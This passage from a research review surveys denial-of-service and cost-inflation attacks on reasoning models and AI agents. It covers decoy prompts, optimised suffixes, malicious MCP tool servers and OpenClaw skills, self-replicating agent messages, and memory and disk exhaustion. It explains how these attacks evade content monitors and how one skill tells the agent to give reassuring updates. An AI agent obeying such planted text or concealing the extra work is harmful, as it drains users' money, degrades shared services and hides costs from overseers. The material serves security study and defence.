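Encoding the questions made o3's HumanEval answers 2.8 times as long with no loss of accuracy. On AIME, where o3's answers are already long, they became only about 1.4 times as long. The decoy had little effect on o3, which could ignore it as unrelated to the question. It was much more effective against o3-mini, whose HumanEval answers grew from 839 tokens to 9,200, while accuracy fell by just over one percentage point. Encoding the questions increased o3-mini's answers to only 2,999 tokens.

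On the programming tasks, the decoy made two open models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, produce long outputs but also sharply reduced their accuracy. QwQ's accuracy on BigCodeBench fell from 63 to 15 percent. Kumar and colleagues found no such drop in their own tests, probably because they mostly hid decoys in retrieved documents, where an extra passage is less conspicuous than in a short programming question. Whether the attack stays hidden thus depends on the application as well as the model.

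*Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses white-box access to find ten tokens that lengthen a model's reasoning when added to the end of a question. The search scores each candidate ending on whether it makes the model more likely to reproduce the important tokens of a long sample answer, more likely to begin sentences with words that open a new line of thought, and less likely to output the tokens that end the reasoning and the answer. It runs for 1,000 steps per question and uses gradients to choose replacement tokens for the ending.

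The targets were two small models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of R1, one based on Llama (8 billion parameters) and the other on Qwen (7 billion). On 50 school-level maths problems from a set called GSM8K, the results were:

| Measure | Llama-based, normal → attacked | Qwen-based, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | 574 → 1,914 | 169 → 1,531 |
| All output tokens | 839 → 2,074 | 479 → 1,724 |
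| Time | 22.2 → 54.9 s | 11.9 → 42.4 s |
| Energy | 4,712 → 12,827 J | 2,535 → 8,188 J |
| Correct answers | 70% → 92% | 82% → 88% |

The main result is a ninefold increase in reasoning for the Qwen-based model. Its final answers became shorter, so total output and time rose only 3.6 times. Accuracy also improved, which suggests that the extra reasoning was not entirely wasted.

Si and colleagues tested how much each part of the score contributed on the Llama-based model. Imitating a long answer raised the reasoning to 1,100 tokens. Adding the penalty for ending raised it to 1,447, while adding the preference for new lines of thought instead raised it to 1,169. Using all three gave 1,914, so delaying the end and encouraging new reasoning seem to reinforce each other.

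The endings transferred unevenly to models that the researchers could reach only through commercial services. Endings developed on the Qwen-based model made the replies of o1-mini and o3-mini about 2.5 times as long, but lengthened those of the full DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ by only 20 to 30 percent. Endings from the Llama-based model slightly shortened the replies of R1 and QwQ. Si and colleagues suspect that transfer works better between models that divide text into the same tokens.

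### ThinkTrap and the one percent figure

Li and colleagues search for prompts that produce long replies by querying the service itself. The attacker sends a 20-token prompt, counts the tokens in the reply, and uses only that count to choose the next prompts. Their method, *ThinkTrap*, searches over lists of 20 numbers because trying random combinations of words would be slow. A fixed random matrix expands each list into a numerical representation of a prompt, and the program picks the nearest real tokens from an open model's vocabulary. An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES samples many lists, keeps those that produce the longest replies, and samples again near them.

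*ThinkTrap* tested eight models in June and July 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and the small Llama 3.2, with a maximum output length of 4,096 tokens. On four of the models, a search that used 10,000 tokens found a prompt that reached the maximum. The others needed up to 100,000 tokens. The search cost between 2 and 44 cents in the examples given. Its method generally produced longer replies than four other black-box methods, including a sponge attack, although the sponge attack did better on Llama 3.2 with a small search budget.

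This result is less dramatic than the paper's phrase "infinite thinking" suggests. The test stopped every reply at 4,096 tokens, so it can't establish that any of them would have gone on forever. That limit is also low for a reasoning model, since o3 used more than twice as many tokens on a normal AIME problem. The budget of 10,000 tokens covers only two full-length replies and a few short ones, so long replies can't have been hard to find on those four models.

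The prompts also transfer poorly to many other models. Those developed for a small DeepSeek model based on Llama produced fewer than 800 tokens on other Llama models. They often worked on models trained on the same DeepSeek-R1 data, which suggests that the weakness comes from training on that data. An attacker would probably have to search for new prompts after each major model update.

In slides about *ThinkTrap* for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Li and colleagues state that 5 to 10 malicious prompts a minute reduced a service's output to about 1 percent of normal. They describe the test as a simulated deployment on a server with several GPUs. They did not stress-test any commercial service, for ethical reasons, so the figure doesn't apply to one.

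The paper's introduction mentions a server with 16 Ascend accelerators and five requests a minute. But the main experiment used an 8-billion-parameter model on four RTX 2080 Ti cards, consumer hardware from 2018, at ten prompts a minute. The output cap was high, at 32,768 tokens. Each prompt kept the server busy for about four minutes, so roughly 40 were running by the time the first finished. After 80 prompts, memory use on the most heavily loaded card had risen from 4 GB to 8 GB, and requests began to fail.

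Li and colleagues repeated the test with lower caps. The server remained stable at 128 tokens, slowed significantly at 256, and at 1,024 behaved almost as it had with the original cap. They conclude that a reasonable cap is no defence. But ten replies a minute of 256 tokens each come to 43 tokens per second, less than Codex wrote for a single user in *TraceLab*. Ten ordinary requests a minute with replies of that length would presumably have slowed this server too. The experiment shows that a few long replies can overwhelm a small server running basic software, but not how many a large provider could absorb.

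### What an output cap limits

Providers limit the length of a reply, so none of these attacks can continue indefinitely. With a cap of L tokens, the output of one call can cost no more than L times the price per token. At GPT-6 Astra's rate, that maximum is $0.20 for a cap of 4,096 tokens and $1.64 for 32,768. If a normal reply has m tokens, the amplification factor for output cannot exceed L/m.

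A single cap is hard to choose because m varies widely between tasks. On average, o3 uses 769 tokens for a HumanEval problem and nearly 10,000 for one from AIME 2025. A cap of 10,000 would cut off many legitimate AIME solutions but still let an attacker make a HumanEval reply 13 times as long. Most of the attacks described here would stay below that cap. The *OverThink* decoy brought o1 to about 7,500 tokens, encoded questions brought o3 to 2,153 on HumanEval, and the ten-token endings brought the small DeepSeek models to around 2,000. An application that handles only one kind of task can set a much tighter cap than a general-purpose assistant can.

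The customer still pays for a reply that reaches the cap. Reasoning comes first and counts as output, so the model may reach the cap before it begins the answer. Kumar and colleagues warn that users could pay for incomplete or empty responses. If the application then retries with the same poisoned page in the prompt, the customer may pay the maximum again.

An output cap also doesn't limit input. A planted document of 125,000 tokens costs $1.25 to read once at GPT-6 Astra's normal rate, six times the most a reply capped at 4,096 tokens can cost. The cap applies to each call separately, so an agent that makes 100 calls can write 100 replies of the maximum length.

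## Inputs that multiply the steps of a task

An agent chooses how many model calls to make, so capping the length of each reply doesn't stop an attacker who can influence that choice. The attacker can increase both the number of calls and the length of each.

The two effects multiply. Over n steps, repeating earlier steps accounts for d·n(n − 1)/2 input tokens, where d is the number of tokens each step adds. If an attack multiplies the number of steps by a and the length of each step by b, output grows by a factor of about a·b and repeated input by at least a²·b. An attack that triples the steps and makes each one ten times as long produces about 30 times the output and at least 90 times the repeated input.

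Some of these attacks stop the agent from finishing its task, while others let it return the correct answer, but later and at a much higher cost.

### Attacks that make the task fail

Even without an attacker, an agent sometimes repeats an action until it reaches its harness's step limit. In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried to make this happen more often. One of their attacks adds text that makes the agent repeat its last action. Another makes it take a harmless action unrelated to the task.

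The largest test covered 144 cases and 36 sets of tools. It ran in an emulator, where a language model makes up plausible results instead of running the tools. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the agent's model, the share of failed tasks rose from 15.3 percent to 59.4 percent under the repetition attack, and to 26.4 percent under the irrelevant-action attack. Repetition also raised the failure rate from 9.1 to 32.1 percent for GPT-4 and from 10.5 to 88.1 percent for Claude 2. Subtler methods, such as paraphrasing the request or replacing letters with similar-looking characters, had almost no effect. All of these models are now several generations old.

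Zhang, Tan and colleagues also built two working agents, one for Gmail and one for analysing data files in CSV format. Neither failed any task without an attack. With the text planted in different places, the failure rates were:

| Location of the text | Gmail, repetition | Gmail, irrelevant action | CSV, repetition | CSV, irrelevant action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 90% | 75% | 85% | 90% |
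| Email or data file | 20% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent's memory | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An outsider usually can't edit the user's request, so attacks through emails and files are more realistic, but they were much weaker. The researchers suspect that the Gmail agent was more susceptible than the CSV agent because its job is to interpret text and act on it, while the CSV agent mostly does calculations.

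The failure rate is also a poor measure of cost, because it counts an agent that stops after one irrelevant action the same as one that repeats itself up to the step limit, which may cost much more. *Breaking Agents* is best read as early evidence that text can send an agent into a loop, since its main results are counts of failed tasks, not tokens.

### Why a correct answer hides the cost

A failed task limits how much the attacker can make the victim spend, because the user notices the missing result and the harness may stop the run or switch to a cheaper model. *OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an early failure as a success for the defence. Its attack is designed to keep the answer correct, because the usual safeguards respond to invalid actions, departures from the goal or breaches of policy, and an agent that acts correctly but slowly does not trigger them.

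In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou and colleagues tested how well existing monitors detect such an attack. They asked each model to judge whether it should abort its own run. They also gave the full record of each run to Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3, two models trained to recognise unsafe content. The monitors flagged fewer than 3 percent of the attacked runs, but they often flagged runs that contained an *OverThink* decoy. The low rate is understandable, since the attacked runs contained no dangerous content and the extra work looked like part of the tool's procedure.

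Although the attack is hidden from someone who looks only at content, it would be obvious to anyone who records tokens per task. In one of these tests, average output rose from 260 to 81,830 tokens per task.

### A tool server that asks for more steps

The attack in *Beyond Max Tokens* works through a tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The attacker either alters the server's text or impersonates the server, but does not change the model, the agent's standing instructions or the user's request. The attack takes effect only when the agent calls the tool for a legitimate reason.

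The altered description requires the agent to include a step number and a long list of filler numbers, in a strict format, with each call. The server responds with a message that the work is in progress and requests the next step. If the agent shortens the list or makes a mistake, the server requests the same step again. After a set number of steps, the server returns the result that the original tool would have returned immediately, and the agent answers the user normally. Most of the extra output is in the tool calls, which the user may never see.

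Zhou and colleagues express the attacker's aim as an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the server text θ that gives

maximum average C, subject to P(task succeeds) ≥ p_min,

where C is the number of output tokens in the whole run and p_min is the lowest acceptable success rate. The average is over requests for which the agent would have called the tool anyway. C leaves out the growth in input, so it underestimates the total number of tokens.

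They search for θ with Monte Carlo tree search, a method better known from game-playing programs. Each node of the tree is one version of the server's text, and each branch makes one small edit from a list of 16 types. To decide which version to explore next, the program adds two terms for each candidate:

average score + K·√(ln(1 + N)/(1 + m)),

where N is the number of visits to the parent version, m the number of visits to the candidate, and K a constant. The second term is larger for versions that the program has rarely tried, so it doesn't settle too early on the first edit that works.

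A trial scores nothing unless the agent goes through the steps in order, and it scores higher if the agent also writes the filler in full. The search therefore starts with edits that encourage more steps, then tries edits that encourage longer output. It edits the error messages only where the agent has been taking shortcuts. A small trial eliminates poor versions before a larger one, and successful texts are saved as starting points for later searches. The score has no term for a correct answer, but the server preserves the answer by always returning the genuine result at the end.

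The tests covered six models on two collections of tool-use tasks, ToolBench (261 requests, 105 servers) and BFCL (203 requests, 80 servers). They used a cap of 16,384 output tokens per call. The average output per request was:

| Model | ToolBench, normal → attacked | Factor | BFCL, normal → attacked | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 260 → 81,830 | 315 | 195 → 77,052 | 395 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 638 → 65,273 | 102 | 770 → 67,585 | 88 |
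| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 → 63,694 | 100 | 389 → 67,656 | 174 |
| Mistral Large | 127 → 61,354 | 483 | 87 → 57,255 | 658 |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 197 → 65,546 | 333 | 157 → 68,464 | 436 |
| Seed-32B | 1,298 → 85,037 | 66 | 950 → 90,298 | 95 |

The abstract's claim of more than 60,000 tokens per request holds in eleven of the twelve tests. The exception, Mistral Large on BFCL, had the shortest attacked output but also the highest factor in the abstract, 658, because its normal output was only 87 tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's output price, the attack would raise the cost of that request from less than half a cent to $2.86. The attacked Seed-32B request would cost more, $4.51, even though its factor was only 95.

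The comparison method in these tests made six tool calls to match the attack. Six replies at the cap total 98,304 tokens, and the attacked runs used 58 to 92 percent of that. Runs with an *OverThink* decoy, which affects a single reply, used at most about 13,000 tokens on the same requests. The comparison is not entirely fair to *OverThink*, because the tasks involved no retrieved documents, so the researchers had to put the decoy in the user's request.

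Energy use rose roughly 100- to 560-fold. The largest increase was from 5.63 to 3,159 watt-hours, for Llama on ToolBench. The attack also took up much of the server's KV cache and slowed other users' work.

The attack lowered task success only slightly for Llama on ToolBench, from 98.1 to 96.2 percent. The largest drop was for Llama-DeepSeek on BFCL, from 95.4 to 76.3 percent. With the attack, a run counted as a success only if the agent both went through the long procedure and gave a correct answer, so the true loss of accuracy may be smaller.

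The search improved the attack's reliability more than it increased the number of tokens used. A hand-written version of the server text produced about 71,000 tokens per request with Llama and 37,000 with Qwen on ToolBench. With Qwen, though, it achieved a long run with a correct answer only 51.3 percent of the time, compared with 80.5 percent for the optimised text. An attacker who could not run the search could still do considerable damage to some models.

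These experiments used a simulator based on an open-source agent framework. Each task involved just one tool, which returned fixed placeholder results. This setup isolates the effect of the server's text, but it also prevents the agent from avoiding the extra work, for example by writing a short program to generate the list.

### A detour through the attacker's page

*OTora* uses a short piece of text to lead the agent to another web page, which contains material that prolongs the agent's reasoning. The attacker does not need to control a tool that the agent already uses.

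The split helps the attacker because agents often shorten or summarise web pages to save context. Ordinary pages are full of menus, reviews and recommendations. A long planted passage may lose essential parts when the page is shortened, while a short one is more likely to survive. The attacker can make the destination page brief and tidy so that the agent reads all of it.

To create the short text, the program looks for points in the agent's response where the agent is already close to visiting another page, then adjusts the text to make the visit more likely. It also varies the wording of the intended action to match how the model would phrase it. With white-box access, the program calculates these changes from the model's gradients. Otherwise, it uses token probabilities from the provider's interface or a substitute model.

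The destination page contains a demanding problem and an instruction that affects later steps. The agents in the experiments use a style called ReAct, in which they alternate between written thoughts and actions. They base each new thought on the entire history, so the instruction can lengthen every thought after the agent reads it. A genetic search improves the page by running the agent and adding up scores for the average increase in reasoning, the correctness of the result and the consistency between runs.

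Li, Mu and colleagues tested a simulated shopping site and two other agents, one for email and one for operating-system commands. The table gives the time per task without and with the attack, followed by the factor by which visible reasoning tokens increased:

| Model | Shopping | Email | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 18 → 170 s (5.1×) | 17 → 182 s (5.3×) | 20 → 200 s (5.7×) |
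| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 30 → 325 s (9.7×) | 30 → 335 s (9.9×) | 38 → 360 s (10.8×) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28 → 310 s (9.1×) | 28 → 320 s (9.3×) | 34 → 345 s (10.0×) |

The delays are long enough to matter even if the financial cost doesn't. The summary of *OTora* for the ICML 2026 conference describes a shopping agent that chooses correctly but takes several minutes to put an item in the cart, which makes it effectively broken.

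Accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of normal in all nine combinations. But each combination had only 50 tasks, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the attacked LLaMA shopping agent's accuracy runs from 88 to 99.5 percent. A moderate loss of accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

These slowdowns occur only when the agent reaches the page and starts working on the problem. The researchers multiplied the success rates of these two stages to estimate that the whole attack worked 76 to 87 percent of the time on the two large open models and 30 to 48 percent of the time on GPT-3.5-Turbo, where they had only black-box access. When they reused text developed on LLaMA against GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the rate fell to between 21 and 26 percent.

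Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. In the main results, the short text sends the LLaMA shopping agent to the page 93 to 95 percent of the time. In three smaller experiments on what seems to be the same agent and method, the rates are 74, 82 and 90 percent. The broad result doesn't depend on the exact rate, but small differences between methods in this paper deserve little weight.

Preparing the attack is also expensive relative to the damage. In one example with GPT-3.5-Turbo, finding the short text cost $9.75, and optimising the page required 900 complete runs of the agent. By default, the attacker repeats both searches for each task. Text developed for one shopping task worked on other tasks only 31 percent of the time with LLaMA and 19 percent with GPT-3.5-Turbo. If the aim is to run up a bill, the attacker will probably spend more than the victim loses unless hundreds of agents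 read the same page. The expense matters less if the aim is to delay an important task.

### A malicious skill in a working agent

The most realistic of these experiments used OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that users can extend with skills. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) packaged an attack similar to the one in *Beyond Max Tokens* as a skill and installed it with OpenClaw's standard installer. The skill's instructions present the extra steps as a check that the data provider requires, and an accompanying script controls when the result is released. Since real services often need several rounds of verification, the agent has little reason to flag the extra steps.

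The agents ran with their usual instructions, files and tools, and commercial models from three companies. The mildest version of the skill called for two stages with a list of 50 numbers in each, and the most demanding for five stages with 2,000 numbers in each. Median use per request for normal tasks and the most demanding version was:

| Model | Input tokens | Factor | Output tokens | Cost at list price |
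|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 → 218,697 | 16.4 | 267 → 1,273 | $0.02 → $0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 → 154,844 | 2.9 | 719 → 3,667 | $0.008 → $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 → 310,394 | 5.1 | 343 → 5,333 | $0.19 → $1.01 |

Most of the increase was in input, unlike in the simulator. The skill required 10,000 numbers in total, but Gemini wrote only 1,273 tokens, too few to have written them all out. It began by generating the numbers itself and then switched to a script. DeepSeek used a script from early on, and its input stayed at around 150,000 tokens whether the skill required short or long lists. Both models still had to go back and forth with the skill and reread the growing conversation each time.

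Claude returned the correct result for the two milder versions but not for the most demanding one. In that run, it spent a long time on trial and error, filled its context window and had to compact the conversation. The run still cost the victim about five times as much as a normal request. The attacker wanted a correct answer to keep the attack hidden, but the model's difficulties exposed it.

Dong and colleagues also tried to defeat the scripts by giving each stage a new value that the agent had to insert into the next list. This stopped the agent from resending the same list, and the recorded runs used more input than before. But DeepSeek read the new value and updated its script, so the change added some coordination work without forcing the model to write out the numbers.

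The attack added a similar number of input tokens for Gemini (about 205,000) and Claude (about 250,000). Gemini's factor in the table is three times Claude's because Claude's normal requests used more input tokens. These factors are also less exact than the amplification factors from the simulator, because the baseline was a comparable normal request, not strictly the same task with the skill removed.

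The dollar amounts are upper limits because they include cached input at the full rate. About 95 percent of Claude's input in the attacked runs was cached. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, as they do on most Anthropic models, the attack would raise the cost of the request from about 5 cents to about 21 cents, excluding the charge for writing to the cache. Caching therefore makes the attack much cheaper for the victim but reduces the factor by which it raises the cost only from 5.4 to about 4.5.

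Whether the user notices depends on the interface. A chat window may display each tool call with its long list of numbers. A terminal that only summarises progress may hide them, and the skill instructs the agent to give reassuring updates for this reason. A scheduled task may show the user nothing while it runs. Dong and colleagues propose a stealth score that is zero if the answer is wrong and otherwise

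1/(1 + visible excess),

where the visible excess combines additional model calls, tool calls, repairs and time, each relative to a normal run and weighted by how visible it is. With everything visible, a Gemini run with nine extra model calls and a 56-second delay scored 0.08. A DeepSeek run with six extra calls and a 24-second delay scored 0.18. The weights are a matter of judgement, and these are single runs, so the scores don't establish which model is easier to attack secretly. They do illustrate that an attack can preserve the answer and still be conspicuous.

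OpenClaw adds costs that would not appear in a simulator with one tool. The instructions for every enabled skill go into the prompt on every call, even when the agent doesn't use the skill. Scheduled tasks could also trigger a malicious skill repeatedly with nobody watching. Dong and colleagues turned off scheduled execution to limit their own bills, so they did not measure that risk.

The simulator results evidently don't transfer directly to this agent. *Beyond Max Tokens* increased output by factors of 66 to 658, while the most demanding skill in *Clawdrain* increased it by factors of 5 to 16. The two experiments used different models and lists, so the gap doesn't precisely measure how much simulation inflates the results. Much of the gap probably comes from the agents' ability to write scripts, and some from the longer prompts that a working agent uses even for simple requests.

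### Work passed between agents

An agent that can start other agents gives an attacker another way to multiply the number of calls. If every agent delegates to b others, and the system permits h levels of delegation below the first agent, the total number of agents can reach

1 + b + b² + … + b^h.

If each agent starts three sub-agents, four levels below the first agent bring the total to 121 agents, and a fifth brings it to 364. Each agent may also make many model calls. A step limit doesn't prevent this growth unless all the agents share it.

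A fixed group of agents can also keep itself busy by passing messages in a circle. In *CORBA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how far their self-copying message spreads. Each agent that receives the message repeats it to itself and sends it to every agent it can contact, so in principle it reaches every agent connected to the first, directly or through others.

The experiments used AutoGen and Camel, two open-source frameworks for groups of agents. Each of ten trials used a randomly chosen starting agent. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack blocked all the agents in groups of three. In groups of ten, it blocked an average of 79 percent in AutoGen and 92 percent in Camel. GPT-3.5-Turbo was more resistant. In groups of ten, the attack blocked 30 percent of its agents in AutoGen and 36 percent in Camel.

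Zhou, Li and colleagues compared CORBA with a simpler repetition instruction similar to the one in *Breaking Agents*. The simpler instruction sometimes worked better in groups where every agent could see every message. In AutoGen groups of five with GPT-3.5-Turbo, it blocked 74 percent of the agents, against 22 percent for CORBA. CORBA did clearly better when each agent could contact only some of the others. In chains, rings, trees, stars and random networks, it blocked between 57 and 98 percent of the agents, while the simpler instruction blocked between 32 and 82 percent. The attack peaked fastest in stars, after about four turns, presumably because the agent in the centre can contact all the others.

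A monitoring model that rated how dangerous the agents' messages were intercepted fewer than a quarter of the attacks. Like the long tool calls, the messages contained nothing obviously harmful.

The agents in these groups talked freely to each other, with no harness to enforce a shared budget or check whether the conversation was making progress. The models date from early 2025 or before. Eight blocked agents each making one call per turn would make 800 useless calls in 100 turns, but the experiments did not measure token use. They measured only how many agents the attack blocked and how quickly.

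## Exhausting the host machine and the shared model server

An agent also depends on resources that don't appear on its token bill. It runs on a machine with limited memory and disk space, and it usually calls a model on a server that many customers share. An attacker who overloads either the machine or the server can stop the service for everyone who uses it.

### When agents release memory and disk space

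*Autonomy Comes with Costs*, a USENIX Security 2026 paper by Luo, Dai and colleagues, examines 20 open-source agents that run as web services. It considers a remote attacker who, as a user, can only type requests to the agent. How the attacker can exhaust a resource depends on when the agent releases it.

A short-lived resource, such as the memory that holds a web page while the agent summarises it, lasts for a single exchange with the user. An attacker must therefore exhaust it with one prompt, perhaps by having the agent load a huge file.

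A long-lived resource, such as the record of a conversation, lasts until the chat session ends, so an attacker can make it grow a little with each message.

The agent never releases a full-lifecycle resource, so an attacker can use up more of it over any number of sessions. One of the agents downloads files for tasks such as literature reviews and never deletes them. It limits the number of exchanges per session and stops each download after 30 seconds, which in practice limits a file to about 300 MB. Still, 34 files of that size would fill the 10 GB disk on the researchers' default test machine.

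Luo and colleagues point out that an attacker could fill the disk almost completely and leave. The next user's ordinary request would then crash the agent, and that user would seem responsible in the logs.

Agents keep much of this data for their developers. Luo and colleagues studied 148 places where the code of the five best-known agents retains data after an exchange. Among the places that keep data until the session ends, only 27 percent store conversation that the model will need later, 36 percent store records for developers, and the rest store session settings. Among those that keep data permanently, 62 percent store operational records such as logs, and 38 percent belong to tools that download files.

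### How AgentDoS searches for cases

Luo and colleagues built AgentDoS to find these problems automatically. It is a fuzzer, a program that tests software by giving it many generated inputs. Ordinary fuzzers make small random changes to their inputs, which rarely produce a sentence that gets an agent to download a file.

AgentDoS first analyses the agent's source code without running it. It lists the places that add data to memory or write to disk, then follows the code to see when the agent releases the data. For a file, it checks whether the agent deletes it after the exchange or at the end of the session. It drops from the list any place that user input can't affect or that already has a size limit.

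A language model then writes a natural request for each remaining place, based on the names of the functions that lead there and the agent's standing instructions. AgentDoS runs the request and gives it the score

S = 0.5·F + 0.5·R − N.

F measures how close the request came to using the intended function. It combines the distance in the code between the agent's path and that function with a language model's rating of the request. R is the percentage of the machine's memory or disk that the request used. AgentDoS measures peak use for short-lived resources and the amount still in use afterwards for the others. N is the number of times AgentDoS has already selected the request, which keeps it from trying the same request forever.

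On a machine with 4 GB of memory, a request that uses 1 GB has R = 25 and gains 12.5 points. AgentDoS rewrites the highest-scoring request and tries again. It first tries to reach the target function, and once a request succeeds, it tries to use more of the resource. It sends the requests in one session or in many, depending on the resource's lifecycle. It reports a flaw only when the agent stops responding.

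### Flaws in 16 agents

AgentDoS found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of the 20 agents. Their distribution was:

| When the agent releases the resource | Memory | Disk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After each exchange | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| At the end of the session | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Never | 0 | 14 | 14 |

Manual review confirmed all 36. At the time of the paper, 15 had entries in CVE, the public register of software vulnerabilities, and all 15 concerned AutoGPT, AgentScope or SuperAGI. The test machines had only the minimum resources each agent required, so a larger machine would take more effort to exhaust.

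An earlier fuzzer, AgentFuzz, found only three of the flaws, even when Luo and colleagues gave it the same list of targets. It reached many of the right functions but had no way to make them use more resources. AgentDoS found only 16 flaws when it couldn't rewrite its first requests.

The paper's claim that AgentDoS finds 94.7 percent of flaws is much less certain. Luo and colleagues checked 103 places that the tool had not flagged and found two real flaws. They added these to the 36 flaws the tool had found, which gave a detection rate of 36 out of 38. But they had checked only about 5 percent of the unflagged places. If the same rate held for the rest, AgentDoS missed about 39 flaws, more than it found. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the true detection rate could easily be near one half.

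### Missing limits and coding errors

Luo and colleagues attribute the flaws to missing size limits and poor management of how long agents keep data. They don't count the flaws by cause, but the lifecycles can be used to roughly divide them.

Most of the 17 flaws in short-lived resources are probably missing limits, because the agent does release the resource when the exchange ends. In one case, an agent fetches every address on a list, even if the addresses are identical, and keeps all the contents in memory until it has finished, with no limit on the total.

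The 14 flaws in permanent storage look more like coding errors. The agent may need a downloaded file during a session, but it has no evident reason to keep it forever. A quota would stop the disk from filling up, but the agent would still fail to delete files it no longer needs.

The five session flaws are harder to classify. A conversation record must grow for the model to remember what the user said, so it mainly needs a limit. But one agent adds every database result to a record that, by default, it never sends to the model. Storing this data serves little purpose, and the model's context limit can't stop the record from growing.

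The clearest coding error is one of the flaws that AgentDoS missed. SuperAGI deletes the files in its working directory after each session, but an attacker can use a crafted file name to make it save a download outside that directory, so the file isn't deleted.

Some of the memory flaws may be closer to algorithmic-complexity flaws than to missing limits, because the test files included deeply nested web pages, which can make certain parsers use excessive memory. Luo and colleagues don't report how many of the failures involved such a parser.

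Luo and colleagues reported all the flaws to the developers. AutoGPT now limits each download to 100 MB and each working directory to 1 GB, and deletes the directory when the task ends. Other developers generally chose input checks, timeouts and quotas, though some repairs were still unfinished when the paper was submitted. Developers also said that limits are hard to set. A literature review may require many large files, and nobody can predict exactly which ones the agent will need again.

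### Processes, connections and paid services

AgentDoS covers only memory and disk space, and there is less evidence about the host's other resources. An agent that can run commands can overload the machine with processes, for example by obeying the process-copying command that Unit 42 found.

Connections run out when tools hold them for too long. Suppose a service can keep 100 connections open and each normally lasts two seconds, so it can handle 50 new connections a second. If 90 are waiting for a page that never finishes loading, the remaining 10 can handle only five a second. Users then wait even though the machine's processor may be almost idle.

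An agent that uses paid outside services can exhaust its owner's money instead of the machine. A token limit would not have capped spending on the servers the DN42 agent rented.

### How long requests crowd out other users

Luo and colleagues expect attacks on the model itself to have little effect on other customers, because commercial providers manage resources well and isolate customers from each other. But requests on the same server still share its KV cache.

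Suppose the cache can hold 100 ordinary requests, and five requests each grow to 12 times the usual size. Those five take up the space of 5 × 12 = 60 ordinary requests, which leaves room for 40 others. The server now holds 45 requests instead of 100, and 11 percent of them use 60 percent of the cache.

An attacker could keep five such requests running with very little traffic. If each takes four minutes, one new request every 48 seconds is enough. Li and colleagues designed *ThinkTrap* to send requests slowly so that the attacker never exceeds the service's rate limit.

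Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of their malicious tool server, which draws agents into a long series of wordy tool calls. They ran 25 agent tasks at a time on a machine with eight H200 GPUs. Peak use of the KV cache rose from typically under 1 percent to between 35 and 74 percent. They also ran a fixed, harmless workload on the same machine and recorded how many tokens it processed per second:

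| Model | ToolBench, normal → attacked | Fall | BFCL, normal → attacked | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3,594 → 1,672 | 53% | 3,563 → 1,668 | 53% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 4,602 → 1,793 | 61% | 5,093 → 1,738 | 66% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 3,753 → 2,324 | 38% | 3,734 → 2,410 | 35% |
| Mistral Large | 2,898 → 1,716 | 41% | 2,871 → 1,740 | 39% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 3,812 → 2,106 | 45% | 3,845 → 2,130 | 45% |
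| Seed-32B | 4,001 → 1,417 | 65% | 4,082 → 1,536 | 62% |

The attack reduced throughput by about 50 percent on average. The paper claims that it consistently halves throughput, but only three of the six models lost half or more. *OverThink* decoys reduced throughput by 20 percent at most and often had no effect.

All the agent tasks were under attack at once, so these results don't establish how much one malicious tool would slow a large service.

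*ReasoningBomb* (2026) tests smaller shares of malicious traffic, replacing up to 10 percent of a set of short factual questions with prompts that cause very long reasoning. The malicious prompts take up most of the computing time and roughly halve the rate at which the server answers the other questions. These two results are nearly the same, because the server can't use the time taken by malicious prompts to answer anything else.

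### Why longer answers may delay nobody

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, argue that attacks do little harm to other users if they only lengthen answers. They ran an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on one L40S GPU, using the serving program vLLM with up to 16 requests in a batch. Even when malicious prompts made up half to three quarters of the requests, other users waited only 3 to 5.7 percent longer for their first token and about 7 percent longer for each token after that.

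The reason is that vLLM rebuilds the batch at every pass, so a long answer ties up only one place. Wang and colleagues calculate that one malicious request adds at most

(time to read its prompt) / (number of places in the batch)

to the average wait of another user. With 16 places and a prompt that takes 0.1 seconds to read, this is about 6 milliseconds, however long the answer becomes.

The calculation assumes that the server has spare capacity and enough memory. If long requests fill all the request slots or the whole cache, new requests must wait. In a later experiment by Wang and colleagues, the encoded questions from *ExtendAttack* raised the average wait on a small DeepSeek model from 0.08 to 13.29 seconds. Their conclusion that such attacks are largely ineffective is therefore too strong for a server near its limits. Their results probably differ from those of the other studies because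 of the server load and the measure used, since an attack can slow the writing of answers without delaying their start.

### Fill and Squeeze

Wang and colleagues designed an attack called Fill and Squeeze that pushes the server to its memory limit. It exploits the scheduler, the part of vLLM that decides which requests run.

Waiting requests enter the batch in order of arrival, and each running request needs more memory as its answer grows. In the Fill stage, the attacker sends requests that produce long answers until there is too little memory for the next request in line. This causes head-of-line blocking, in which the scheduler admits no new requests, even if a smaller one further back would fit. In the example of a cache with 100 places, eight requests of 12 times the usual size would take 96, leaving four. If the next request needs five places, it blocks all the requests behind it,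 including those that need only one.

In the Squeeze stage, the attacker sends shorter requests that push memory use just over the limit. The scheduler makes room by evicting the request it admitted most recently, often another user's, and returns it to the front of the queue. Depending on the version, vLLM either moves the evicted request's keys and values to the computer's main memory or discards them and recomputes them later.

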